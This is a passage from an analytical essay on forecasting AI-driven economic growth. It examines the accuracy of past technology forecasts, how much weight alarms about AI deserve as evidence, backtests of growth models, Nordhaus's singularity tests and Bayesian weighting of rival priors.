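| Fye and colleagues, forecasts for 11 or more years ahead | The event happens within 30% of the forecast wait, early or late | 14% |
| Albright | The forecast looks correct in hindsight | About 80% for computing and communications, under about 50% for other fields |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | The development happens, or fails to happen, as predicted | 72% |

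Much of the gap between 76% and 14% probably comes from the different definitions of success in the second column. If someone forecasts a technology for twenty years from now, Fye and colleagues count the forecast as a success only if the technology arrives between year 14 and year 26. Kott and Perconti would also count it if the technology arrived in year 3. A forecaster who cares about the pace of change should put more weight on the stricter test, because predicting a technology much too late is also an error about pace.

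The 76% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. Forecasters expected nine of the 18 mental health events and ruled out the other nine, so guessing with a coin is a reasonable comparison. A coin would get at least 13 of the 18 right about 5% of the time. The military forecasts have no such comparison, and some of them contradict each other. One source predicted that no ground or air platform would have an electromagnetic gun, and another that a gunship would carry one. If nobody builds such a gun, the first forecast is right and the second is wrong, so including both sides of an argument automatically produces some successes.

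Kott and Perconti admit a more serious gap: they didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. A forecaster could score 100% by listing safe bets and missing everything important. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) again reports accuracy of 76% or better, depending on the definition. That figure is the share of predictions that came true, so it can't show what share of changes somebody predicted.

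The difference between kinds of technology is more useful. Statements about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright's results show a similar divide. He suggests that by 1967 the cost and power of computers were already following steady trends that a forecaster could extend.

*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022) assesses hundreds of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who commissioned the work from the research group Arb, explains on Cold Takes that he chose them because people already called them the "Big Three", without checking how their predictions had turned out. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and excluded their novels. Among predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were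 each right about half the time, and Heinlein closer to 35% of the time. Karnofsky found many of Asimov's correct predictions impressive and many of Heinlein's obvious, such as the prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

Many of Heinlein's misses concerned space travel. In 1949 he wrote that people would have space travel in much less than fifty years. Arb's scorers marked this as wrong because the context was about elderly people retiring to the Moon, although Sputnik flew eight years later and astronauts landed on the Moon within twenty. With statements this vague, a different scorer could easily change a writer's success rate by several percentage points. The selection of writers may also be somewhat biased, because those whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous might never have joined the Big Three.

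Leech concludes that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky thinks that if forecasts of transformative AI are only as reliable as Asimov's, or even Heinlein's, they still deserve to be taken seriously. That seems right as a reply to people who say nobody can know anything about the distant future. But a 50% success rate across hundreds of predictions doesn't mean each new prediction has a 50% chance of coming true. Most of those predictions were about particular inventions, and lasting changes in economic growth are much rarer.

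Muehlhauser surveyed studies like these in 2019 and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was overconfident. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable." The precise forecasts were often about quantities that change slowly. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4% too high, but anyone could have come close by extending the trend.

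### Changes that forecasters missed

Forecasters also make the opposite error and miss changes that do come. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people's incomes near subsistence, when Britain was already industrialising. We have no failed predictions of an industrial revolution to compare with his mistake, because nobody has searched the eighteenth century for them as thoroughly as Muehlhauser searched the twentieth for failed predictions about AI.

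The recent record on AI includes errors in both directions. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) recounts that a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had tended to predict faster progress than occurred. Over the next two years, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, progress in language models surprised most experts. A forecaster who had corrected for the apparent bias of 2021 would have made larger errors in 2022 and 2023.

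In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and found a large error of this second kind. In 2022, the institute had asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, how AI would score on three tests by mid-2025 and when it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of less than 9% and the superforecasters just over 2%. In 2026, the institute reported that the latest benchmark results suggested its median expert was still underestimating progress.

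These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. All four questions concerned the same technology over the same three years, so one surprise about language models could have caused every miss. The superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or so, which may be poor preparation for forecasting a fast-growing technology.

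Forecasters who expected very rapid progress have erred the other way. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated that progress on the measurable quantities was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that ratio held, each year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. So at about the same time, one group of forecasters predicted progress that was too slow and another predicted progress that was too fast, and we can't infer the direction of the next error from the fact that forecasters have been wrong about AI.

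### What an alarm does to the odds

The effect of false alarms is easiest to see with odds. Suppose that prominent people predict an imminent transition in every decade that has one, and also in nine out of ten decades that don't. The Bayes factor of an alarm is then

probability of an alarm with a transition / probability of an alarm without one = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

If the prior probability of a transition in a decade is 3%, an alarm raises it to 3.3%. If people raised alarms in only one quiet decade out of ten, the Bayes factor would be 10, and the same alarm would raise the probability to about 24%.

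Frequent false alarms make the next alarm nearly worthless as evidence. But a forecaster who ignores it ends up back at 3%, not below it, because a false alarm is mainly evidence about the people who raise alarms. Time passing without a transition can lower the prior, but the waiting-time rules already account for that. Someone who lowers her estimate because nobody built AGI in sixty years, and then lowers it again because people in those sixty years wrongly predicted AGI, has counted the same failure twice.

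Priors based on the alarms themselves are an exception. Someone in 1970 who gave AGI a 50% chance by 1990 only because Minsky seemed confident should have lowered that estimate to what it would have been without him once she learned that his confidence meant little.

Suppose a forecaster starts from Davidson's central estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and at first thinks confident predictions from AI laboratories are strong enough evidence to raise it to 50%. If she then decides that the record of such predictions justifies a Bayes factor of only 2, her probability falls to about 15%. If she decides they are no evidence at all, it falls to 8%, and the history of hype alone gives her no reason to go lower.

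The calculation also requires the share of real transitions that prominent people predicted, which nobody knows. Malthus's example suggests it is below 100%. Suppose it is 95%. Then an alarm has a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, while a decade without alarms has a factor of 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. The absence of alarms is more informative because alarms are nearly constant. If people predict only half of all transitions but still raise alarms in 90% of decades without a transition, an alarm lowers the probability from 3% to 1.7%. This could happen if people make such predictions mainly during fads, but there is little reason to assume it, since there have been only two transitions and there are no records of what anyone predicted before the first.

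Many alarms at once are stronger evidence than one only if the people who raise them think independently. Eighteen independent alarms with a Bayes factor of 1.1 each would multiply the odds by between 5 and 7. But the 18 futurists in Muehlhauser's collection discussed AI with one another for years, so their forecasts together may provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

### "They were wrong before, so they are wrong now"

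This inference holds only if the rate of false alarms is high, and that rate depends on whose predictions we count. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. The database contains only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992 of human-level AI. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn against excessive expectations.

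If we count only the hopes of leading researchers, the false alarm lasted for 17 of the 60 years between 1956 and 2016, or 28% of the time. An alarm from them would then have a Bayes factor of up to 3.5. If we add the futurists and treat them as active from 1990, false alarms cover 72% of the period, and the factor falls to at most 1.4. Karnofsky relied on Muehlhauser's review when he chose not to discount careful estimates heavily because of past hype. The history seems to support him, though the review is one person's short study and, as Karnofsky acknowledges in *AI Timelines*, nobody else formally reviewed it.

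The inference also assumes that present forecasters work as past ones did. Many early optimists relied on the false theory that a program which mastered chess would capture the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. They also expected to learn within years how the human mind works. Nobody now bases a forecast on chess, but forecasters still use other old methods. The three predictions from 1971 to 1992 all extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's, and Davidson's computation clock starts from a similar comparison.

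A new method doesn't guarantee a different forecast. Grace observes that Kurzweil's predictions were about the same whether or not he mentioned the growth of computing power. If people tend to choose a date first and find a method to support it later, better methods will do little to make their forecasts more accurate. A forecast deserves the most credit for its method when the forecaster could have reached a different answer and would have published it.

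Suppose a forecaster can't tell whether today's alarm comes from better methods. She thinks it equally likely that present forecasters are like the old ones, who raise alarms in 90% of quiet decades, or that they are more careful and do so in only 20%. Both kinds would always predict a real transition. It is tempting to average the two Bayes factors, 1.1 and 5, and get about 3. But the false alarm rates are what she should average:

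1 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8

The result is much closer to the lower factor because an alarm is itself some evidence that she is dealing with careless forecasters. A reasonable suspicion that forecasters haven't changed can therefore remove most of a forecast's value, even if she thinks they quite likely have changed.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research in a 1965 report for RAND, and the field hardly answered him. Muehlhauser expected to side with the field, but after reading the report he judged the criticism largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, in a talk about his paper with Sotala, is less flattering and says Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. The two accounts are compatible if Dreyfus was right about the methods of the 1960s and wrong about what later methods could do. Muehlhauser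 notes that Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. Someone who trusted Dreyfus because the optimists had failed would have been right for decades, but unprepared for what later methods achieved.

### "Sceptics were wrong lately, so expect acceleration"

Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, looks back at people who bet their careers on AI a decade ago, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of its Claude models. He thought this was a bad bet at the time and now asks what he should learn from having been wrong. The question is a good one, but his examples are people whose bet paid off. Other people made similar bets on other technologies, and few of them are now famous enough to be written about. The history of AI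 hype has the opposite selection problem, because its failures are the cases people remember.

Even a fair sample of sceptics' mistakes would be weak evidence that growth is speeding up, because people can underestimate a quantity whose growth rate never changes. Suppose something doubles every seven months and a sceptic expects it to double every year. After three years she expects an eightfold rise, but the actual rise is about 35-fold, even though the growth rate has stayed constant. She should use the seven-month doubling time in her next forecast. To forecast acceleration as well, she needs separate evidence, such as a shrinking doubling time.

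Errors in forecasting AI test results may not carry over to forecasts of the whole economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants underestimated the pace of AI progress, but they also expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power to fall faster than it did. Their errors therefore don't show a general tendency to underestimate technology, which a forecaster could correct by predicting faster progress everywhere. Results from Albright and from Kott and Perconti also suggest that accuracy in forecasting computing doesn't imply accuracy in other fields. This matters for economy-wide forecasts because most of what an economy produces involves physical work or people's time.

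The test results that surprised experts are some evidence for a transition, since AI that was about to transform the economy would probably do well on tests first. Suppose a forecaster thinks that results as good as those of 2025 had an 80% chance if AI will cause a transition within thirty years, and a 50% chance if it won't. The Bayes factor is 1.6, which would raise a prior of 8% to about 12%. If she has already updated on the results, learning that they surprised experts adds almost nothing, except as a reason to trust the experts less.

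A forecaster who trusts all predictions less should assign more probability to extreme outcomes in both directions. Armstrong's main advice, after studying the AI predictions, was to increase uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster expects world growth to average 2% a year, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one percentage point. She gives growth above 5% a probability of about 0.1%. If past errors persuade her to double her standard deviation, that probability rises to about 7%, even though she finds forecasters of rapid growth no more credible than before. The probability that the economy shrinks by more than 1% a year rises by the same amount. To widen only the side she already favoured, she would need evidence about the direction of change, and a record with errors on both sides doesn't supply it.

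## Testing rival priors and weighting them

Past forecasting errors give little reason to lean towards either acceleration or steady growth. A forecaster who is unsure which to expect can instead test each view against data and weight it by how well it did. The comparison is fair only if both views make the same kind of prediction and neither uses data from after the prediction date.

### How a backtest produces a score

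A backtest of a growth model takes five steps:

1. Choose a past date, such as 1900, and fit the model to data from before it.
2. Use the fitted model to work out a full probability distribution for the next observation, such as world output in 1910.
3. Find the probability that this distribution gave to what actually happened, and take its natural logarithm. This is the logarithmic score.
4. Add the new observation to the data, fit the model again and predict the next one.
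5. Add up the scores.

Output can take any value within a range, so in practice step 3 uses the probability density, the height of the distribution's curve at the actual value.

Exponentiating the difference between two models' log scores gives the Bayes factor. Say that one model gave a 70% probability to something that happened, and another gave it 40%. Their scores are −0.36 and −0.92, which differ by 0.56, and e^0.56 is 1.75, the same as 0.7/0.4. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the difference between the models' total scores gives the Bayes factor for the whole period in the same way. A model that finishes 3 points ahead gave the data about 20 times the probability that the other did.

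A forecaster also gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks something is 70% likely, she can expect an average score of −0.61 if she says 70%, but −0.76 if she says 90%. If she gives 0% to something that then happens, her score is minus infinity, and no earlier success can make up for it.

This test requires each model's standard deviation as well as its central estimate. Two models might both predict growth of 3%, one with a standard deviation of half a percentage point and the other with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If growth turns out to be 6%, the first is wrong by six standard deviations and the second by one.

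### Why the errors need a model too

Roodman complains that most earlier papers on very long-run growth didn't describe their methods precisely or give standard errors. In the discussion of Garfinkel's critique, he explained that this matters because a model that defines output only as some curve plus an error fits any data. The error absorbs every gap, even if the curve is the outline of the Manhattan skyline.

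To be testable, the model must also include assumptions about how large the errors usually are and whether one error helps to predict the next. Suppose someone fits a population curve that flattens after 1950, but actual population keeps rising. The errors after 1950 will all be positive, which would be very improbable if they were independent, so the curve is probably wrong.

Roodman's own model meets this requirement because its equation includes random shocks. He used it to test the hypothesis that growth over the past million years had a constant rate apart from shocks, and the data clearly rejected it. But nobody in this debate believes that hypothesis, so rejecting it doesn't help in choosing between a smooth acceleration and a series of jumps.

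Roodman's backtest showed the model's errors since industrialisation more clearly than his fit to all the data up to 2019, which included the figures the model was supposed to predict. But before about 1500 there were often too few observations to fit the model, so the backtest covers only about five centuries and one transition.

The backtest shows where one model went wrong, but not whether a rival would have done better. To test this, Christiano asked a critic of smooth acceleration to write down a probability distribution over possible histories, which he would score against a random hyperbolic model like Roodman's. The critic could choose whichever periods and places had trustworthy data, or supply new figures. Christiano expected to win, because sums of exponentials that he had fitted to data up to some year had predicted the next century badly. But he admitted that his attempts were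 a poor test, since no supporter of that view had written down a model that he could judge without hindsight.

The critic sketched a model with five parameters: one for the average number of doublings in a growth phase, two for how much faster each phase is than the last, one for the size of random shocks, and one for how gradual the transitions are. He said a good version would be challenging to design. He also proposed a different test, which asks whether world output will grow more than eightfold in the next T years, where T is the time it last took to double. At a steady 3% a year, T is about 23 years, so growth would have to average more than 9% a year over the next 23. Christiano objected that the answer has almost always been no. He counted at most one yes in all of history, while the critic counted two.

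The choice of test could determine which prior scores better. On a hyperbolic curve with Roodman's B of 0.55 and no shocks, output always grows about threefold in the next T years, so the answer to the critic's question is no at every date, even shortly before the explosion. Only a jump or a very large shock can produce a yes. A total score over all the data depends much more on how well each model predicts the ordinary centuries between transitions. Someone forecasting the next transition has good reason to prefer the critic's question, but one or two cases are far too few to score the models on it.

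### What the historical record can't settle

When a record contains so few transitions, a single one can determine the result. Suppose one model gives a transition a 1% chance in every decade and another gives it 0.01%. A hundred decades without a transition favour the second model by 2.7 to 1. If the next decade contains one, that decade alone favours the first model by 100 to 1, and the full record favours it by about 37 to 1. Historians who disagree about whether one change was a sudden transition or happened gradually can therefore also disagree about which model the record favours.

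The early figures are reconstructions, and the assumptions behind them can favour one model. Roodman filled in missing income figures before 1500 by tying them to population, so his series shows average world income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, though historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. De Long used a different rule, which implies that income rose by more than a fifth between AD 1 and 1000, while Angus Maddison's estimates, which Roodman uses for those two dates, show a slight fall.

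Published estimates of early population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. He gives the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones, but this can't correct a mistaken assumption that runs through the whole series. A backtest from 1700 also isn't quite what a forecaster in 1700 could have done, because modern scholars produced the data and knew what came next.

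Errors that come in runs make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each of ten decades favours one model by 1.5 to 1, and the decades are independent, the total Bayes factor is 58. If they all reflect two long episodes, such as a postwar boom and a slowdown, the evidence may be closer to two observations, for a factor of 2.25. A model that allows for runs can avoid this mistake, but it requires estimating how long the runs last from the same short record.

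Hindsight also affects which models people test. Hanson knew about farming and industry when he chose to add exponentials together, and Roodman knew that growth had accelerated when he chose a hyperbolic equation. A backtest keeps later data from influencing the fitted constants, but not the choice of equation. The only complete remedy is to write down the models now and test them on future data.

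### Nordhaus's tests

A forecaster can ask what the economy should look like shortly before growth speeds up, instead of scoring models on ancient data. The economist William Nordhaus did this for the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which considers the idea that advances in computing and AI could make growth accelerate without limit. The figures here come from a 2017 draft of the paper.

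In his model, whether growth accelerates depends on how easily producers can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, producers respond to cheaper computing by spending a larger share of their budget on it. Information capital then accounts for more and more of production, and growth accelerates because the economy can produce more of this capital. If the elasticity is below 1, the share falls, and the slow growth of labour limits economic growth however good computers become.

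Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25, and technology that makes capital 10% more productive every year. Growth took about 70 years to become explosive. Wages also grew ever faster, even though workers received a shrinking share of income. From this model he derived six tests:

| Test | Expected if growth is about to accelerate | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
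| Substitution between capital and labour | Elasticity above 1 | About 1, so ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen |
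| Hidden productivity gains from computing | Faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration |

Two of the six results, the trends in capital's share of income and in information capital, point towards acceleration. Nordhaus extended both to estimate when growth would pass 20% a year. In his simulation, this happened when capital's share was about 80%. The trend in capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years, and the trend in information capital would take more than a century. These dates deserve little weight. In his model, capital grows faster as its share rises, so if the model is right, a straight line probably gives too late a date. If the model is wrong, the 80% threshold has no clear meaning. He also warns that some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or errors in the data.

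He also tested whether growth could speed up more slowly, through people spending a growing share of their income on the products that improve fastest. In data on 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson reads the six tests as rejecting four of the model's predictions. That slightly overstates the result, because Nordhaus calls the substitution test ambiguous. That test is also the most important of the six, since the model can't produce an explosion unless the elasticity of substitution is above 1.

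The negative results are good evidence against an explosion that was already close when he wrote, but much weaker evidence against a later one. Growth in his simulation took decades to become explosive, and AI that began to improve itself after passing some threshold might not show up in national statistics before then. Suppose the probability of mostly negative results is 20% if explosive growth is ten years away, 80% if it is fifty years away, and 85% if it never comes. The results then favour "never" over "in ten years" by about 4 to 1, but over "in fifty years" by less than 1.1 to 1.

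### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* revises Nordhaus's list of tests and updates it every month. It keeps three: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It drops substitution and hidden productivity because timely estimates are hard to get, and the ratio of capital to output because the expected direction is unclear. That ratio could rise at first, as companies build up capital before automation raises output, then fall if each machine produces more and more. Nordhaus's finding of a falling ratio is therefore weaker evidence against acceleration than his table suggests.

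The lab added measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to twelve. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise before explosive growth arrives. In the 1 July 2026 edition, the lab rated six indicators as neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. It found mild evidence of a transformation in four, strong evidence in two, and no decisive evidence overall.

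To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to pre-2020 data, usually starting in 1997, and simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat after 2010. A reading higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one higher than 95% counts as strong evidence. If the indicators were independent and their trends had gone flat, six or more of the twelve would pass the 80% threshold only about 2% of the time.

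But the steady view also allows for rising trends. The two indicators with strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, and the lab describes both as continuing their historical rise. Someone who expects old trends to continue would have predicted this too. The lab deliberately chose a rule that counts a persistent trend as evidence, but the rule tests each indicator against stagnation rather than steady change. Several indicators also measure overlapping kinds of capital, so the twelve indicators are not independent tests. The ratings for output and productivity distinguish the rival views better, and they remain neutral.

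Small changes in the ratings mean even less. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier edition and mild in July, but in the July note it still described rates as elevated and not decisively outside their historical range.

### Questions that divide the rival views sooner

A forecaster who can't wait until mid-century can look for questions that will resolve in a year or two and that divide the rival views. If an outcome is equally likely under both views, it has a Bayes factor of 1 and doesn't change their relative weights, however dramatic it is. She also has to write down each view's probabilities before she knows the answer, because supporters of either view can usually explain a result afterwards.

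American productivity growth seems a natural choice for testing priors, but estimates can differ even for a past year. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of 2.7% for 2025 by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab. That is nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%, and he thinks earlier investments in AI are starting to pay off. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist*, gives 1.9% for the same year, just below the long-run average of about 2%.

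Suppose the steady view predicts productivity growth of 1.5% for the year, the AI view predicts 2.5%, and both have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The year's growth then favours the AI view by 2 to 1 if Brynjolfsson's estimate is right, but favours the steady view by about 1.1 to 1 if the other estimate is right. Disagreement about one year's figure can therefore change which view the evidence supports.

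Several years of data would be much more informative. If growth averaged 2.5% over five independent years, the Bayes factor in favour of the AI view would be about 12. Brynjolfsson himself says that confirming a trend will take several more periods of sustained growth. Some forecasters have already acted on the early figures. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that the Congressional Budget Office first included an expected productivity gain from AI in its baseline forecast in February 2026.

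Even a reliable answer would test only part of the accelerating view. Productivity growth could rise by a percentage point for a decade because companies had learned to use AI, as it did with earlier technologies, and then return to its old rate. Someone who expects steady growth until a sudden transition in 2045 makes the same predictions for 2027 as someone who expects steady growth forever. Short-range questions about growth can't distinguish these two views, but questions about what might cause the transition could.

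### Allowing for breaks that haven't happened yet

Most statistical forecasts assume that the latest trend will continue, even when the data contain several past changes of trend. A better forecast allows for further changes, or "structural breaks". *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2006) presents a method for using past breaks to estimate how often future ones will come and how large they will be.

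One forecasting method divides the history of a series into regimes and estimates how the series behaved in each, including its usual level, how slowly it returned to that level after a shock, and how much it fluctuated. The method treats these regimes as draws from one common distribution, whose centre and spread it also estimates. It uses the lengths of the regimes to estimate the chance of a break in each period. The forecast averages over all the possibilities, such as no break, one break at any date, or two breaks, with a new regime drawn from the common distribution after each break.

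The present regime matters less as the forecast gets longer, because it is less likely to still hold. With a 1.5% chance of a break each month, it has an 83% chance of lasting one year but only a 40% chance of lasting five.

In a 2004 working paper, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They fitted it to data from 1947 to 1997, found six breaks, and forecast each month of the next five years. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points. Three ordinary methods, which relied on the whole record, relied on only the latest five years, or gave more weight to recent data, had typical errors between 2.00 and 2.06 points.

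The improvement is large, but all sixty forecasts started from December 1997, and interest rates fell sharply after 2000. The forecasts that assumed no break were too high for the same reason month after month, so the result is closer to one success than to sixty. It still supports the idea that past breaks can help predict how wrong a trend might be.

The method is much harder to apply to world growth, because the common distribution would have to be estimated from only two transitions. In Hanson's preferred model, the doubling time fell by a factor of 246 with farming and 144 with industry. Although these factors are similar, they give a 95% range for the next one from about 0.5 to nearly 70,000, if the logarithms of such factors follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread are both unknown. The record is therefore compatible with anything from a doubling time twice as long as today's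 to an enormous acceleration.

More examples would narrow the range only if the next break resembles the earlier ones, which the method assumes by drawing every new regime from the same distribution as the old ones. Both economic transitions sped up growth, so a distribution with a narrow spread around them would give a slowdown almost no chance, although a shrinking population could cause one. Machines that replace human researchers would be a new kind of cause, and neither farming nor steam power shows how large their effect would be. Pesaran and colleagues suggest that the chance of a break could depend on other variables, such as oil price shocks, but estimating their effect requires a record that contains similar shocks.

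A forecaster can widen the distribution to allow for a new kind of break, but she can't learn from the data how much to widen it. This choice had some influence even with data from seven interest-rate regimes. When Pesaran and colleagues assumed in advance that regimes varied little, their estimates for all the regimes clustered around the average. For a break with no precedent, the assumed spread determines nearly the whole result, and the forecaster has to base it on an inside view of the cause.

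### Weighting two models: an illustration

If more than one model remains after testing, a forecaster can combine them instead of choosing one. She starts with a weight for each, multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to the data, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. Pesaran and colleagues did this with models that had between one and seven breaks in the past. Equal starting weights became 82% for six breaks, 18% for seven and almost nothing for the rest. Combining the models barely changed the forecast, because the two leading models had nearly the same forecast. Forecasts based on rival views of economic growth differ much more, so the weights have a larger effect on the combined forecast.

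In this example with invented numbers, a steady model predicts average growth of 3% over the next ten years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An accelerating model predicts 7%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Both distributions are normal, and the forecaster gives each model a weight of 50%. Average growth then turns out to be 3%.

The steady model gave this result a density of 0.399/1.5, or 0.266. The result is one standard deviation below the accelerating model's prediction, so that model gave it a density of 0.242/4, or 0.060. The Bayes factor is

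0.266 / 0.060 ≈ 4.4

in favour of the steady model, and the weights become about 81% and 19%. Suppose that the accelerating model gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by mid-century, and the steady model gives none. The combined probability is

0.81 × 0 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 9%

After a decade in which growth exactly matched the steady prediction, the chance of an explosion is still almost one in ten. Reporting only the weighted average of the two growth predictions, 3.7%, would hide that chance.

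| Change to the example | Final weight on the accelerating model | Chance of explosive growth by mid-century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 9% |
| Growth turns out to be 4% | 26% | 13% |
| Growth turns out to be 5% | 45% | 22% |
| The accelerating model starts with a weight of 10% | 2% | 1% |
| The accelerating model's standard deviation is 2 | 9% | 5% |
| The accelerating model gives an explosion a 25% chance | 19% | 5% |
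| The accelerating model gives an explosion a 90% chance | 19% | 17% |
| The steady model gives an explosion a 2% chance | 19% | 11% |

The starting weight matters most. Lowering it from 50% to 10% reduces the final probability by a factor of more than seven, and the backtests provide too little evidence to choose between the two. The effect of the standard deviation is easier to overlook. A model that misses by 4 points gets its best possible score if its standard deviation is also 4, so the original numbers favor the accelerating model. With a standard deviation of 8, its final weight would be 14%.

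The result can change far more if the forecaster counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose growth was 3% in each of ten years and she treats each year as a separate test with the same distributions. The Bayes factor becomes 4.4^10, or about 2.7 million, and the probability of the accelerating model falls to almost zero. That would be right if the accelerating model's standard deviation represented independent yearly noise. But if it mostly represents uncertainty about a rate that persists for the whole decade, the later years add almost no evidence, and the factor stays near 4.4.

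She should also check whether the accelerating model still implies a 50% chance of an explosion after a decade of 3% growth. Slow growth is evidence against the faster versions of that model as well as against the model as a whole. If only its slowest versions remain plausible, the chance of an explosion by mid-century might fall to 25%, as in one row of the table.

Both models could also be wrong. A forecaster can't score "something else", because it doesn't give a probability to any particular result, but she can reserve some weight for it, say 10%. The two models then contribute 8.3 percentage points to the chance of an explosion, and the total lies between 8% and 18%, depending on what she thinks would happen if neither model holds.

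### Why a small weight can dominate the average

The weight given to a prior can barely affect the most likely outcome and still greatly change the expected value (the probability-weighted average of all outcomes). Roodman notes that random shocks typically make very high output more probable in his model. He has argued that giving the model even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast of stagnation makes expected future output infinite, because the model assigns a positive probability to infinite output.

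The effect remains if output has a limit. Suppose that steady growth of 3% makes the economy 4.4 times larger in fifty years, while an explosion makes it 1,000 times larger before it reaches some limit. With a 9.3% chance of an explosion, expected output is

0.907 × 4.4 + 0.093 × 1,000 ≈ 97

times today's. The explosion contributes about 96% of this, although the median outcome is still 4.4. Even if the accelerating model had a final weight of only 1%, and so gave an explosion a 0.5% chance, the explosion would contribute more than half of expected output.

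This is a strong reason not to round small probabilities down to zero, but it gives little support for expecting an explosion. Raising the assumed limit from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies expected output by almost ten without any new evidence about growth. Expected output is also a poor guide to the opposite risk. A 9% chance of total collapse would lower it by only about 9%, because output can't fall below zero.

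How much the explosion should matter for a decision depends on what the extra output is worth. Steady growth provides 2.1 doublings of output in fifty years, and the explosion provides 10. If each doubling is equally valuable, the explosion accounts for about a third of the expected value, even though it accounts for 96% of expected output.
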